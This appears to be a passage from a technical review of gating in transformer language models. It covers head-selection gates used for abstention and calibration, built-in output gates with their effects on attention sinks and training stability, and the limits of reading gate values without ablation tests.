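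Removing the commitment-promoting components also had a surprising result. The models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The margins support this, since removing the components lowered the AUC for separating the two kinds of question by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

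A small classifier that used the selected components' contributions to decide when to abstain was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins and 69.4% for a classifier using random components from outside the selection. Some of this advantage may come from the initial filter, which favoured components that distinguish the two kinds of question. Comparing the selected components with candidates that passed the filter but failed the gating test would show what the gates added.

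Other studies from 2026 use gates that are exactly 0 or 1. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to find heads that make a model favour statements from its context. The search stops once the model prefers an alternative, so it finds enough heads to change the preference but not necessarily all the heads involved. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looks for heads that control whether a model reports a signal that researchers inject at one position. In three models, changing the outputs of 2.8% to 4.2% of the heads made such reports more or less common on new test cases. During validation, the chosen heads had larger effects than the same number of random heads from the same layers. The study uses the name "gate heads" for two different sets, one selected to increase reports and the other to suppress them.

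Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tried to make models less overconfident by removing attention heads. They sorted multiple-choice answers by correctness and by whether the model's confidence was at least 50%, then fitted gates separately for each group, using the model's own answer as the target even when it was wrong. They combined the heads that facilitate confident errors with those that do not facilitate confident correct answers, and removed the six to eight with the highest scores.

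The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test with four options per question. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. In the first row, Ren and colleagues removed no heads and only rescaled the model's confidence, a standard remedy:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None, confidence rescaled | 60.1% | 0.057 |
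| The selected six to eight | 61.2% | 0.049 |
| All that facilitate confident errors | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| All labelled as interfering with confident correct answers | 42.7% | 0.069 |
| Random heads, matched in size | 21.1% | 0.433 |

Removing all the heads that facilitate confident errors left the model no better than guessing, so these heads evidently do much more than cause errors. A head that helps the model process the question or produce a valid option facilitates both right and wrong answers, so gates fitted only to the errors will select it. The contrastive method of Nam and colleagues would be better suited, because it could preserve correct answers while removing confident errors.

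The row for interfering heads is also hard to interpret, because removing heads that truly interfere should raise accuracy, but here accuracy fell by 17 points. Ren and colleagues use the same definition as the software documentation, so the heads they call interfering are irrelevant ones in the original scheme. Removing irrelevant heads should not lower accuracy this much either. But Ren and colleagues typically fitted the gates on fewer than 50 examples, which may be too few to identify the heads the model does not need.

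The improvement from the selected heads is small, and accuracy varied by about six points between runs. Removing six to eight random heads out of 1,024 would be unlikely to reduce a model's accuracy to chance, so the random set in the last row was probably as large as one of the broader selections. A fairer test of the gates would remove six to eight random heads and measure the calibration error again.

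## Gates built into large language models for training stability

Gates built into a language model from the start compute new values for every token, unlike gates fitted later to a frozen model. The built-in gates could therefore, in principle, help to explain a single prediction, but developers add them for other reasons, mainly to reduce error and make training steadier.

### A gate on each head's output

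Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants. In the best one, each attention head computes its weighted sum of value vectors as usual, and a gate then multiplies the result. If yᵢ is a head's sum for token *i*, and xᵢ is that token's normalised vector as it enters the layer, then

gᵢ = sigmoid(xᵢW)

new yᵢ = gᵢ ⊙ yᵢ

Each head has its own learned matrix W. The gate can have one value for each of the 128 features in the head's output or a single value for the whole head. The layer then combines the heads with an output matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

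The table compares positions for the gate in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. Each version trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better:

| Position of the gate | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 6.03 | 58.8% |
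| No gate, 16 more heads | 201 | 5.95 | 58.5% |
| Queries | 201 | 5.98 | 58.7% |
| Keys | 25 | 6.02 | 59.2% |
| Values | 25 | 5.82 | 59.2% |
| Head outputs, one value per feature | 201 | 5.76 | 60.8% |
| Head outputs, one value per head | 1.6 | 5.79 | 60.1% |
| Combined output of the layer | 100 | 6.02 | 59.4% |

One gate value per head achieves nearly nine-tenths of the best improvement with very few added parameters. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's position between the value matrix and the output matrix. In an ordinary head, only a weighted sum separates these matrices, so they act as a single, more limited matrix. A gate between them prevents this, but a gate on the combined output does not, because it is applied after both matrices.

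Normalising each head's output without any gate lowered perplexity to 5.85, a drop about two-thirds as large as the best one. Much of the benefit may therefore have little to do with selecting useful heads.

### Why a head without a gate needs a sink

In ordinary language models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Softmax weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing useful to contribute must distribute its full weight among the tokens. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, weight placed there adds almost nothing to the output.

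A gate can achieve the same result without a sink. Suppose that four tokens have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the head should contribute as little as possible:

| Head | Attention weights | Weighted sum | Gate value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06 | – | 0.06 |
| With a gate | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The attention maps look completely different, but both heads write the same number.

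Another remedy adds a learned constant b to the softmax, as if there were an extra token with a score of b and a value of zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is exactly equivalent to a gate:

new weight = ordinary weight × sigmoid(log Σ e^(s) − b)

According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss gives each attention head a constant b, which adds e^b to the softmax denominator. If Σ e^(s) is 4 and e^b is 12, every attention weight shrinks to 4/16 of its ordinary value, or a quarter. The constant acts as a gate that closes when all the attention scores are low.

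Qiu and colleagues measured how much attention the first token received with different gates. The last row uses a modified sigmoid that cannot go below 0.5:

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Head outputs, one value per feature | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| Head outputs, one value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Head outputs, same values for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
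| Values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Head outputs, same values for all tokens | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The attention sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can come close to zero. This fits the explanation that heads use sinks to avoid adding much to the output. A gate on the values cannot reduce a head's output for the current token alone, because it weakens a token for every later token that attends to it. Removing the sink does not seem to be the main reason perplexity falls, because a gate shared by all heads left much of the sink in place and still reached a perplexity of 5.80.

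Gates also helped when Qiu and colleagues extended trained models to longer texts. On RULER, a test of long inputs, models with and without gates scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). After a further extension to 128,000 tokens, the models with gates scored 58.8, compared with 31.7 for those without. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that developers now deploy models with other architectures and longer inputs.

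### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks do affect the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds in image Transformers. The first lets a head do nothing, while the second has a value vector of ordinary size, which the head copies to many positions at once. The two look alike on an attention map, but setting the sink's value vector to zero changed the network's final features very little for the first kind and substantially for the second.

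They then trained an image Transformer with the gate from Qiu and colleagues. Do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If language models behave similarly, a token that still attracts heavy attention in a gated model is more likely to matter than one in an ungated model, but Fesser and colleagues did not test this.

### Steadier training

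During the training of a large model, the loss sometimes jumps, and a high learning rate can stop the model from learning. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with and without gates, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. They narrowed other layers of the gated models to keep the sizes equal. At a learning rate of 0.0053, perplexity was 7.36 without gates and 7.10 with them. At 0.008, training failed without gates, while the gated model reached 7.08.

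One possible reason is that gates prevent extremely large activations, which cause rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the largest activation per layer averaged 1,053 without gates and 94 with them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because training at the high learning rate still failed when Qiu and colleagues clipped the outputs of an ungated model's layers at 300 or 100.

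Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined the learning signal. If every later token attends to the first one, the first token's value vector receives a gradient from all of them:

gradient at v₁ = Σₜ aₜ₁(gₜ ⊙ δₜ)

Here aₜ₁ is the attention from token *t* to the first token, gₜ is the gate at token *t*, and δₜ is the gradient at the head's gated output. Small gate values shrink every term, much as the gates in Attention U-Net weaken gradients from background regions. In a model with 410 million parameters, the gradient at the first token was 25 times the average for other tokens without gates, and about 6 times with them.

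Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba's Qwen team announced in September 2025, uses this type of gate, according to Kim and colleagues. Released models such as Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss now include explicit ways for an attention head to contribute little or nothing to the output.

### What a small gate value means

Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that the gated model computes much larger head outputs than a model without gates, then shrinks them to a normal size. Averaged over the layers they analysed, the mean absolute size of the outputs fell from 0.71 before the gate to 0.05 after it, about the same as in the model without gates. An average gate value of 0.12 therefore does not mean that the heads are mostly switched off, or that they contribute only 12% of what they would in an ordinary model.

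The fall is also larger than the average gate value implies, since 0.12 × 0.71 is about 0.09. If both averages describe the same model and text, the gates must reduce large outputs by a larger factor than small ones. Comparing heads therefore requires multiplying each head's gate value by its output, as Deshmukh and colleagues did with EEG features.

Even this product measures only how much a head adds to the residual stream. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) states that such a gate "only controls how strongly each head contributes to the residual update". Later layers may still amplify a small contribution or leave a large one unused.

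The gate also acts after the head has combined information from different tokens, so its value cannot show which token the information came from. The attention weights give some evidence of that, but a head with a striking attention map may contribute little because its gate value is near zero. Attention rollout has the same problem in a gated model, because it ignores the gates.

Gate values can follow a regular pattern even when the gates make almost no difference to the loss. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with one gate value per layer. The values were low in early layers and higher in later ones, but the loss was 2.133 without the gates and 2.134 with them. These gates have the same value for every input, so the output matrices can absorb them.

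No study appears to have tested whether the gate values in models like those of Qiu and colleagues predict the effect of ablating heads. Kim and colleagues came closest by setting the gates of a trained model to 1, which increased the gradient at the first token, but they did not measure how the model's answers changed.

A direct test would remove one head's output at one token and measure the change in the model's prediction. Comparing the same head at different tokens would be fairer than comparing different heads, because each head may have its own scale. Another test, which MHEX also lacks, would replace each head's gate values with their average over many tokens to show whether the differences between tokens matter.

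### An almost closed gate that changed the answers

Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, ran such a removal test on a simpler gate and found that the gate's value was a poor guide to the result. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, four extra tokens describing how regions of the picture relate to each other. The model's own weights stayed frozen, apart from small trainable additions. A single learned gate, tanh(γ), multiplied the extra tokens. It started at zero, and training could adjust it to let in more of the new information.

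Farazi and colleagues report that the gate ended at or near zero in every design they trained, including 18 runs on two other models. "Near" covers a wide range, since one gate ended at −0.36. To find out whether the model used the extra tokens, they replaced them with zeros but kept their positions. The table gives the attention on the four positions as a multiple of what they would receive if attention were spread evenly. "Rescaled" tokens have the same length as ordinary text vectors, while "raw" ones are about 36 times as long. Accuracy is for questions about relations between objects, except in the last row, which uses a broader set of questions:

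| Extra tokens | Attention: zeros | Attention: real content | Accuracy: zeros | Accuracy: real content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled, learned gate of −0.36 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| Raw, learned gate of 0.005 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 50.7% | 44.0% |
| Raw, gate forced to 1 | 35.5 | 11.1 | 50.7% | 12.2% |
| Rescaled, no gate | 13.4 | 20.6 | 60.8% | 48.5% |

The gate of −0.36 barely changed accuracy, while the nearly closed gate of 0.005 lowered it by 6.7 points. The 0.005 gate raised accuracy by 1.5 points on a test that required choosing the right caption, so its effect also depends on the task.

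Such a small gate value can matter because the model normalises every token before computing attention. Nothing else occupies the extra positions, so normalisation enlarges whatever the gate lets through. Suppose a token's entries have a typical size of 1 and normalisation divides them by √(mean square + 0.00001). A gate of 0.005 reduces the entries to 0.005, but normalisation brings them back up to 0.85.

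Attention was no better a guide to whether the model used these positions. In the first three rows, they received more than 30 times the even share of attention when they held only zeros, so they were acting as sinks. The tokens without a gate received 13.5% of all attention, about 21 times the even share. Zeros in the same positions still received 13 times the even share, so the high figure does not by itself show that the model used the tokens. Real content did the most damage in the row where it attracted the least attention. Farazi and colleagues conclude that attention on such positions cannot show whether the model uses them, and recommend ablation instead.

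The kind of ablation matters too. In the first row, deleting the four positions raised accuracy to 53.4%, compared with 50.5% when they held zeros. The zeros were therefore not neutral, and a test that used only one of these baselines would be incomplete.

Normalisation is less likely to undo a gate on an attention head. The model adds the head's output to a vector that already contains other information about the token. Normalisation then rescales the whole sum, so it cannot restore the head's share.
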